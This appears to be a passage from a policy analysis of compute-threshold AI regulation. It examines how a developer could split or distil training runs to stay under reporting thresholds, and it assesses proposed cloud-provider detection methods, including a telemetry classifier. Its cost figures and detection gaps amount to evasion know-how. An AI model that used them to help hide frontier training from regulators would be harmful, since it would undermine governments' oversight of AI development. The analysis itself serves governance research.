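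The developer would have to notify the Commission about the teacher only if the AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that it doesn't. She points out that an internal OpenAI research model played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work essential to a product it supplies to others. Training a commercial student might well qualify, but the Commission would first have to learn that the teacher existed.

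Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A regulator could apply the rules to any student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The teacher rule seems better targeted, because the lower threshold would cover many students of smaller teachers. Either way, the regulator would need to know that the developer had used distillation, which cloud invoices would not show.

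Pistillo and Villalobos's third technique, model expansion, means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and training the larger one further. In the studies they collected, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses in this way, so splitting the work between a small model and its expansion doesn't hide any compute. But the guidelines don't adjust for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos would set a lower EU threshold for expanded models, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, to allow for the largest savings, 2 × 10^24.

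They also warn that a developer can use less compute to train a model and more each time it answers a question. None of the three laws counts the compute used to answer questions towards its threshold. But the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer, so this is a poor way to save money on a popular product.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

Splitting a training run would not affect a rule based on a model's measured abilities, since a model trained on four clouds would get the same test scores as an identical one trained on a single cloud. Such a rule could also catch a distilled model that is more capable than its low compute total would indicate.

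According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A more efficient training method would therefore not have taken a model out of the bill's scope. Lawmakers replaced this test with fixed thresholds for compute and cost. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether cost and compute were the right triggers, or whether the state should assess a system's actual risks instead.

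A rule based only on test scores would apply to a developer later than a compute threshold, since there is nothing to test before training starts.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, even if its developer used less than 10^25 FLOP. For now, only the compute threshold obliges a developer to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find models below the threshold itself. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks to the compute threshold without a new law.

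## What a divided run costs

Dividing a training run leaves chips idle, uses extra compute or produces a weaker model. These losses are close to zero if the developer trains in stages, moving from one provider to the next. If it trains at several sites at once, they depend on how many sites there are and how fast they can exchange data. The added cost may be a small share of the bill for an undivided run with two large sites, but it can be many times that bill with thousands of tiny ones.

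### Handing a model from one provider to the next

To continue a training run elsewhere, the developer has to move the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts them. The usual optimisers keep two running averages for every parameter, which makes three numbers per parameter at four bytes each. For a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to 4.8 terabytes. A link of 10 gigabits a second would carry it in about 64 minutes.

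If 32,000 H100s sat idle for the hour it takes to transfer the model, the developer would waste about $95,000 of a $205 million bill. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives carried a thousand times as much data. The training text is larger than the model, but the developer can copy it in advance, while the run is still going at the first provider. Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which would take 14 hours to copy at the same speed.

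Moving a training run between providers relies on familiar engineering, because large runs often fail and developers regularly save their progress so that they can resume. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Resuming in another company's data centre needs no new science, but engineers have to install the software, test the network and perhaps rearrange the model for a different number of chips.

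Arranging contracts and chips is harder. The second provider needs 32,000 free chips on roughly the day the first contract ends, and it would probably rather lease them for a year than for 45 days. Overlapping the two contracts to be safe costs about $2.3 million a day, and leaving a gap delays the model's release. Splitting the run into a hundred stages is worse, because an hour's handover after every 21 hours of training adds about 5% to the schedule, even if all hundred-odd contracts start on time.

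### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

Even inside one building, large runs usually train several copies of the model in parallel, each on its own group of chips, a method called data parallelism. After each batch of data, every group calculates a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to move each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they start the next batch with identical copies.

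A long run has hundreds of thousands of batches. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the training time if the groups had only home internet connections. For a model with 671 billion parameters and 235,000 updates, each exchange would take about eight days at 60 megabits a second, and the run would last 5,000 years. On the 10-gigabit link that the sequential developer uses once in the handover example, each exchange would take 72 minutes, and the 235,000 exchanges would still take 32 years.

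Keeping the copies identical also makes every machine wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, describes how a single failed or slow chip can stall the whole system. Failures become more frequent as clusters grow, so large companies have a reason unrelated to regulation to loosen the synchronisation.

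### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training skips most of these exchanges. The simplest version is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. If the groups synchronize every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth of the data.

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, improves on how the copies are combined. Suppose all the copies start a round with parameters θ, and copy m ends it with θ_m after H steps alone. Its total movement is

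Δ_m = θ − θ_m

and the average movement of M copies is

Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, whose momentum carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. This produces much better models than plain averaging, which would set the new parameters to θ − Δ. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments extended the gap to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance.

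Later methods also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them one after another while the chips keep training, so the chips wait very little. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

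Copies of a model that train separately on different data diverge, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. The penalty grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster.

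### Runs that have spanned several sites

Several groups have trained models this way, mostly to pool scattered hardware or to make training more reliable.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines, over the internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | About 20 participants, over the internet | Computing 94.5% of the time |
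| Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Single GPUs in five US data centres | About 65% of single-site speed |

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and its machines synchronised for 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it scored 32.7%. Meta's older Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7% on the same test.

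Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind by compute, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware join, coordinated the participants through a blockchain, and scored each contribution to weed out bad ones. At least 70 participants took part, with an average of 17 in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold.

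The resulting model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B at 65.6%, although Meta trained that model on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of spreading out the hardware. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) compared it to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

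Covenant's network was also small, with 160 chips across twenty participants who had eight B200s each. That is about half the number a data centre abroad may supply to Chinese companies without a licence under the November export rule.

A developer that controlled every site would have an easier job than Covenant did, because it wouldn't need to guard against saboteurs or pay strangers to keep participating. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls training "distributed" when one organisation runs it across several sites, and "decentralised" when a community runs it without a central coordinator. Compute structuring usually falls into the first category.

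Google DeepMind's test was of the first kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained its 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centres can get without laying new cable. Each site exchanges updates with a central coordinator, and the others continue if one falls behind or drops out. In tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that training across eight separate groups of chips produced models about as good as ordinary training did. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run and again matched the quality of synchronised training, although the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest.

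This also matters for enforcement. If a provider discovered part of a divided run and closed the account, a system of this kind could continue training on the remaining sites.

Orion-100B, from mid-2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute, roughly 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP by the parameter method. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run that split the model into 16 consecutive parts, each on a different GPU, so that no participant had to hold all of it. Macrocosmos, the company behind the run, stopped it for cost reasons after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. Cruz calls the economics compelling, but the run was too short to produce a useful model, so it is evidence only about speed. Pluralis, which also splits models this way, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs.

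Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against roughly fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to sustain that growth. Even Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that once outpaced the world's top 500 supercomputers combined, would have managed only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A well-funded developer that rents its chips doesn't face that limit.

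### Rahman's simulation of many tiny sites

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how far a developer could get under much worse conditions. He used the rules of a proposed international agreement that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. His hypothetical developer owns its hardware, keeps every site at or below that size, and connects them over home-grade internet at 100 megabits a second. Inspectors are looking for the developer.

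The developer may train for up to 740 days. Rahman derived this limit from the idea that an overly long run will fall behind one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's rates of progress the limit would be about four and a half months, but he assumed that the agreement would slow progress enough to make two years worthwhile. To reach the same total compute in four and a half months, a developer would need at least five times as much hardware.

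| Compute target | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one well-designed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman estimates that dividing a 10^25 FLOP run this finely costs about three times as much as using one cluster. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the cost of the divided run by more than 120. The cost of a single cluster rises roughly in line with its compute, so the divided run would then be more than thirty times as expensive.

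Slower connections also raise the cost. Hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs $13 million if the sites have 1-gigabit-per-second connections, $119 million at 30 megabits per second, and $2.8 billion at 10. A government could in theory make such runs unaffordable by slowing everyone's internet, but Rahman rejects that as politically unacceptable. He also doubts that monitoring internet traffic would expose the runs.

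### Why the 10^26 model is worth so much less

Rahman converts the operations that the chips perform into equivalent compute in two steps. He first multiplies them by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, which is itself a product of several smaller losses:

- Copies drift apart between exchanges. This costs roughly 2% to 10% in his cases.
- Compressed updates are slightly inaccurate. He puts this loss at about 1%, based on Covenant-72B.
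- Averaging many copies that trained on different data wastes some of their work. This is usually the largest loss, and the factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- If the developer splits the model itself across sites, it must also compress the intermediate results that pass between them.

The second step adjusts for model size. A tiny site has little memory, so the developer must train a smaller model than it would in a large cluster. Beyond a certain point, training a small model further achieves much less than using the same compute on a bigger one. Rahman estimates this loss of efficiency with the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for the best balance between model size and training data.

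In the 10^26 case, the efficiency factor is 0.39 and the size factor is 0.21. The chips must therefore perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster, and because the model is undersized, the run is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, although better training methods would make a new model more capable than GPT-4. Renting chips in one place for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $43 million at the late-November rate. The developer in the simulation buys $3.8 billion of hardware, which it could reuse or sell.

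The EU and California count the operations a developer performs, including wasted ones. With an efficiency factor of only 0.15, the chips in the $441 million case perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, far above California's threshold of 10^26. A developer can therefore cross that threshold for much less than $3.8 billion, but the resulting training is equivalent to only 1.2 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

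Rahman warns that the numbers become unreliable at this scale. He fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. His cases use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. With more pessimistic assumptions about splitting a model across sites, one of his large cases loses 49% of its value. The scaling law for model size is also uncertain and could be wrong in either direction.

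Some of his other choices favour the developer. He assumes that it has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text, more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web, and that every site finishes its work on time. But the size factor probably penalises modest mismatches too heavily. Companies often train small models for longer than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Covenant-72B, which came out after he first built the simulator, performed better than several of its assumptions. The broad finding that a determined developer could pass 10^25 FLOP this way seems much more reliable than the estimated cost of reaching 10^26.

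### Adding memory to the definition of a cluster

The simulation led Rahman to a proposal about how rules define a large cluster. Biden's 2023 order and the proposed agreement both defined one by its computing speed. Chips with the same speed can have different amounts of memory, and a site with more memory can hold a larger model without any increase in speed. Undersized models are one of the main drawbacks of tiny sites, so under a rule that counts only speed, a developer can reduce this drawback by adding memory.

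Rahman would require owners to register a site if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The largest model that fits on an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more. Most ordinary users would be unaffected, since a standard eight-GPU server has 640 gigabytes.

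A 50% increase on $31 million would not stop a rich developer. The extra sites would probably help more, because each one needs premises, electricity and people to install and maintain the machines, and any of those people could report it. The November export rule has the same gap in principle, because TPP measures only speed. But its limit of about 760 H100s per site is so much higher that memory is hardly a constraint, and a memory limit would add little there unless BIS set it very low.

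### Renting a few large blocks

No law in force would push a developer into Rahman's scenario. The developer in the earlier examples rents thousands of chips at a time from commercial data centres, which avoids most of the losses Rahman models. A block of 16,000 H100s has about 1,280 terabytes of memory, hundreds of times what a 400-billion-parameter model needs, so the developer can train a model of the right size. The links are also faster. At 10 gigabits a second, sending one copy of the parameters takes about 21 minutes, and compression like Covenant's would cut that to seconds.

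Large companies already train models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs, divided between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Companies have a strong reason to continue, because few places can supply the electricity for the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on ten gigawatts of power, which Rahman describes as using 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

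The remaining loss comes mainly from reconciling the copies. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 for eight copies can be used to roughly estimate the loss for other numbers of copies. The table assumes that each doubling of the number of copies adds the same proportional loss, and gives the rental bill for a divided run that matches an undivided run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Copies trained in parallel | Compute needed | Rental cost |
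|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | $205 million |
| 2 | 1.14 × 10^26 | $235 million |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^26 | $270 million |
| 12 | 1.6 × 10^26 | $335 million |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $500 million |

These estimates are probably too high for a large model, because experiments suggest that the loss shrinks as models grow, and the Google tests with eight groups found hardly any. By these estimates, a two-way split costs about $30 million extra. The gap between the October price measures is $55 million, so a developer could lose more by choosing the wrong supplier than by splitting the run.

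A hundred-way split would not achieve its purpose, because each piece would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the 10^24 at which Seferis and Fist want providers to start paying attention. To keep every piece below that level and still match the undivided run, the developer would need about 300 pieces and three times the compute, which would cost more than $600 million. It would also have to find 300 blocks of chips without the providers noticing that they were connected.

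The same estimate applies to the earlier example of a Chinese developer that rents from ten unconnected sites, each just under the export rule's limit. Because the developer has to reconcile ten copies of the model, its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, which is still above the EU's threshold.

### Whether division defeats compute thresholds

In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that if data centres had to identify customers above a set amount of compute, an evader could use that threshold to work out how small to make each piece of a training run. He thought three or four pieces might be enough. He did not expect the leading American companies to split runs this way and was more concerned about other developers. He also expected methods for dividing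 training to improve quickly, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers all had reasons to want them.

Ball did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how far apart the data centres could be, or whether the run could use different types of chips. Later experiments support the feasibility of divided runs on all three points, though at much smaller scales than 10^26 operations. Covenant's participants were independent of one another, Nvidia's sites were 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google mixed chip generations.

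In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz took the opposite view, saying that fears of losing track of frontier training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Chips are scarce, and anyone who tried to build the capacity secretly would need billions of dollars and sites too big to hide. According to the article, such sites would probably also need conspicuous new fibre connections.

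The argument about fibre is weaker now that Google DeepMind has trained a model over ordinary connections between data centres, although that model was far smaller than a frontier one. The argument about ownership is stronger, but it applies better to a developer that builds its own data centres than to one that rents. A renter doesn't need to hide anything physical, as long as the dozen owners don't compare their records. Transformer suggests that governments could set up a programme for providers to share information, but none of the rules described so far includes one.

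Cost is therefore a good way to expose a run split into hundreds of small pieces, which are expensive, slow to arrange and likely to end up with the same providers, but it does almost nothing to expose a run split into two or three large ones. Large pieces are easy to notice individually, though, because few customers rent 16,000 chips. If a provider asked such a customer about its other suppliers, a customer hiding a divided run would at least have to lie.

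Reinforcement learning could shift this balance. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored best. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate machines can do without constant contact. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effects of reinforcement learning were still poorly understood. If it takes up a growing share of training compute, a developer could spread that share over many providers with little loss in quality, and to each provider the customer would appear to be using a finished model to answer questions.

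## A proposed method for detecting divided runs

Splitting a run into two or three large pieces adds too little overhead to expose the developer, so someone has to identify the pieces as parts of one run. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers do this, mostly with records they already hold. Providers would pick out jobs that might be large training runs, then add up each customer's jobs to see whether they amount to a run that needs reporting.

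Seferis and Fist published the method in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026 and concluded that detection is probably feasible and practical. They argue from possible cases and report no experiments, so there are no measured detection or false-alarm rates. The studies of low-communication training that they cite date from 2023 and 2024, when the largest tests used models with about a billion parameters.

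### What the method assumes

The method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the main facts about each job without seeing the customer's code or data. These include the hardware, the hours, the network traffic and how busy the chips are.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which could use customer identifiers instead of names to protect privacy.
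- Developers want a new model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist don't try to make secret training impossible. They want to stretch it to three years or more, by which time the rest of the field will have moved on.

The assumption about records is the safest, because providers already hold most of this data. The assumption about identity is weaker. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers, but the US requirement proposed in January 2024 never took effect.

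The largest gap is reporting between providers, which Seferis and Fist concede exists only in part. They consider the obstacle political because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Heim and colleagues, whose proposal Seferis and Fist build on, warn that sharing details of customers' training runs could also expose trade secrets and raise antitrust problems.

The method covers only rented chips. A company that trains in its own data centre has no provider to report it.

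### Sorting the jobs

The provider starts by asking the customer what a job is for. If the customer says training, the provider takes its word and labels the job "training". Otherwise the provider works out three quantities and compares each with a threshold:

- the total operations the chips could perform at peak speed during the job, with a threshold C of 10^24
- the speed, which is that total divided by the job's duration, with a threshold R
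- the bandwidth between machines, with a threshold B set near that of the best GPU connectors.

A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as "training". If it reaches one or two, it counts as "potentially training", and if it reaches none, as "non-training".

Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't evade this test by disguising a training job, because adding pointless activity only increases its operations and traffic. They also prefer false alarms to missed runs.

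Sorting by peak speed is stricter than sorting by useful operations. In the earlier example, a run was cut into just over 100 parallel pieces, each doing slightly under 10^24 useful operations on 320 H100s. At peak speed the same chips could have done 2.5 × 10^24, so every piece counts as "potentially training". A developer whose chips reach 40% of peak would need about 250 pieces to avoid the label.

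However, the "potentially training" label is weak evidence that a customer is training a model, because meeting one threshold is enough to receive it and almost every modern GPU cluster has fast links. A company that uses such a cluster only to answer its users' questions would get the label because of its bandwidth. The provider therefore has to do most of the filtering when it adds the jobs together.

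### Adding the jobs together

This step takes one customer's identity and a list of the jobs that the customer is running or has booked. For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last, the provider looks at the jobs it has labelled "potentially training" and does three sums:

1. It adds up jobs that follow one another, which would reveal a sequential split.
2. It adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D, which would reveal a parallel split.
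3. It adds up both kinds, in case the developer combined the two.

C is the legal threshold, such as 10^26. The provider marks the customer for inspection if any sum reaches C or its average speed reaches R.

The speed test catches nearly all the runs that the method detects. Seferis and Fist want R low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years to train at that speed. If R is 10^26 operations divided by three years, any set of jobs that reaches 10^26 operations within three years must average at least R. The test of total operations therefore adds only runs that last longer than three years.

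The speed test also flags customers whose totals are far below 10^26 operations. Someone who rents 1,100 H100s for a weekend reaches R, although the chips could do only about 2 × 10^23 operations in that time. A regulator could require a customer to reach both thresholds instead of either one. That would clear the weekend customer, but a developer who booked chips a month at a time would not be flagged until the total had passed 10^26.

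The list of jobs includes only those that the customer is running or has booked. Taken literally, this means finished jobs drop off the list, so if a developer ordered the second stage of a sequential split after the first had ended, its compute count would start again from zero. Providers could close this gap by keeping records for as long as a run might last, which is at least three years under the paper's assumptions.

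### Who rents 1,100 chips

Seferis and Fist give no figure for R, but their description is enough to calculate one. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so for a run of 10^26 operations

R = 10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second.

That is roughly the combined peak speed of 1,100 H100s. Rahman lists a rack of 72 newer GB200 chips at 1.62 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the limit is about six and a half racks. If the run had to take at least four years, the limit would be about 800 H100s.

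This is not a large amount of hardware in 2026. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) say in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that start-ups worth over a billion dollars now commonly have thousands of GPUs of the latest generation. They work out costs for three typical customers. The table compares these customers with the speed limit, assuming that Nvidia's GB300 and B200 chips run as fast as the GB200.

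| Typical customer | Whole cluster, as a multiple of the limit | Main or average job, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,184 GB300s, training one large model | 11 | 9 |
| 2,048 B200s, research with many small jobs | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| 512 H200s, answering users' questions | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The result for the research customer depends on what counts as a job. If the provider treats the whole rental as one job, the customer is far above the limit. If it treats each 64-chip experiment as a separate job, the customer is far below, because the method adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange a lot of data. A provider that rents out a whole cluster may know nothing about the experiments run on it.

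Market revenue gives a rough ceiling on how many customers exceed the limit. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) put the revenue of neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, at $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Renting 1,070 H100s for a quarter costs about $6.9 million at the late-November rate of $2.95 an hour. If all neocloud revenue had come from customers exactly at the limit, there would have been about 1,300 of them.

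The true number was surely much lower, because some customers rent many times that amount. If half the revenue came from a few giant contracts and the rest from customers averaging five times the limit, about 130 customers would have been above it. But neocloud revenue had more than tripled in a year, and these figures leave out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so several hundred customers above the limit today seems a reasonable guess.

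Seferis and Fist assume that false alarms would be a small burden because only a few companies can afford frontier training. Few companies can, but the limit applies to anyone with 1,100 chips. Several hundred inspections would be manageable for a well-staffed agency but too many for a group like the EU's 36-person model evaluation unit.

### Raising the limit

A regulator could raise the limit of 1,100 H100s to reduce false alarms without weakening the method much. The current limit assumes that chips run at peak speed for three years. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 2,700 chips to finish 10^26 useful operations in that time.

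Eighteen months also looks like an overestimate of how long developers will wait. At today's pace of progress, Rahman's limit on the length of a worthwhile run is only about four and a half months. Seferis and Fist doubled their 18 months to get a safe limit. Doubling four and a half months instead gives a limit of about 4,300 H100s. A developer that wanted a particular dangerous ability and didn't care about keeping up with rivals could still wait longer.

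But a higher limit makes evasion easier. The table covers a developer who uses a different name for each piece, keeps every piece under the limit, and wants to match an undivided run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. It uses the earlier rough estimate of what a developer loses by reconciling many copies of a model.

| Speed limit | Pieces needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 H100s | About 70 | $465 million |
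| 4,300 H100s | About 12 | $335 million |

An undivided run costs $205 million, so the low limit would more than double the developer's bill even if no provider connected the pieces. The developer would also have to operate as 70 separate customers.

Progress in training methods, however, pushes the limit down. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If regulators lowered the 10^26 threshold to keep pace, the speed limit would drop from 1,070 H100s to about 360 after one year, and many more ordinary customers would exceed it.

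### One customer at a time

The provider adds up jobs one customer at a time, so the method requires someone to have already established which accounts belong to the same developer.

In the earlier example, a developer with three affiliates and four providers signed twelve contracts of about 3,200 H100s each. Every contract is three times the speed limit, so the method would mark all twelve without linking them. But an inspector who examined one contract would find a legal, unremarkable job of 10^25 operations, and would still have to link it to the other eleven.

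A run split into smaller pieces would not be inspected at all. Ten contracts for 750 H100s each, under ten different names, would each be below the limit, although together they would run at seven times the limit. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of names, but this would help only if every provider gave the same developer the same identifier.

Heim and colleagues also expect detection to be much harder across several providers than across one provider's data centres.

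### Whether there are fewer than ten providers

Seferis and Fist say the exact number of capable providers isn't significant, but it matters in practice because every provider has to join the reporting system. A developer can send part of its run to any provider that stays out.

Their figure seems about right for an undivided run and is close to Heim and Pilz's count of about a dozen companies. The wider cloud market is also concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63%, although that share covers all cloud services.

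But a provider needs much less capacity to host one piece of a divided run. Nanos and colleagues compare prices for their 5,184-chip training cluster across three classes of provider, which together include sixteen companies. Each cluster is equivalent to about 11,800 H100s, so three of them could finish 10^26 operations in under three months at 40% utilisation. Some of the sixteen companies may not have a cluster that size to spare, but a developer would need only three that do.

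Even more companies could host smaller pieces of a run. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds and rated 84, which together covered 95% of the rental market by volume. The unrated companies averaged 0.04% of the market each, so a reporting system could probably leave most of them out, but it would still need dozens of members instead of fewer than ten.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that just finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be "a formidable challenge" for an evader. With 84 rated providers, this is probably no longer true if each piece of the run needs only a few thousand chips. The difficulty of finding that many providers was always a weak protection against splitting a run into two or three parts.

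### Traffic between the sites

The sites in a parallel split have to keep exchanging updates, which leaves a trace that a sequential split doesn't. The method uses this trace to decide which simultaneous jobs are part of the same run. Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin.

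For a model of 400 billion parameters at four bytes each and 235,000 updates, the full exchange would be about 376 petabytes. With a thousandfold reduction, D is about 376 terabytes. Seferis and Fist think that traffic on this scale would stand out, because a training run normally exchanges nothing with the outside world. They also expect the traffic to come at regular intervals, which would give providers a pattern to look for.

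Low-communication training has improved since the studies the proposal cites. If sites synchronise every 100 steps and compress each exchange as much as the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B did, the total falls to about 26 terabytes. To detect such a run, D would have to be less than one ten-thousandth of the full exchange, instead of one thousandth.

A lower D would include more ordinary customers. Nanos and colleagues agree that little data will probably move in or out of a cluster that trains a single large model. But their research customer has 25 petabytes of fast storage and keeps more data elsewhere, so transfers of 26 terabytes might be routine for it.

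Other researchers doubt that traffic would reveal a split. Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think providers might detect a parallel split from the volume of data and the addresses a cluster communicates with, but that developers could probably mask the pattern. They add that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to address the risk. Rahman points out that encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, leaving only its volume and route to analyse. He believes the problem favours evaders, though he calls for more research.

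Part of the disagreement arises because Rahman considers a different observer, a government searching the whole internet for sites of 16 chips that use less bandwidth than an average American home. A cloud provider knows which of its own customers have thousands of GPUs and can see where their data goes. If a large cluster is in steady contact with addresses that belong to another provider, the two companies could compare records. That is much easier than searching the internet, but it requires the information sharing that Kryś, Sharma and Egan consider essential.

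Neither side in this dispute tested the idea on a provider's real traffic. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail for training that needs almost no data exchange. Some researchers have trained parts of a model independently and joined them at the end, though only at a small scale.

### Telling training from other work

The method would be much more useful if a provider could tell training from inference (running a finished model). The provider could then rule out most companies that rent large clusters only to serve their users. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to do this and present it as the foundation that Seferis and Fist's method needs.

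The classifier uses nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari collected them once a second, which doesn't slow the customer's work or reveal the customer's model or data. The readings differ between training and running a model because a chip in training also calculates corrections to the model. Training on a text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running a model over it. The classifier also looks for the repeating cycles of training.

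Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine chip models from a laptop GPU to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. In each of five rounds, they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on the ones it had missed.

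| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs, from 30 seconds of readings | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Training recognised as training | 98.9% |
| Other work mistaken for training | 3.06% |
| Disguises the classifier had not seen, on average | 92.2% detected |
| Disguises spread over several chips, not seen before | At least 99.6% detected |
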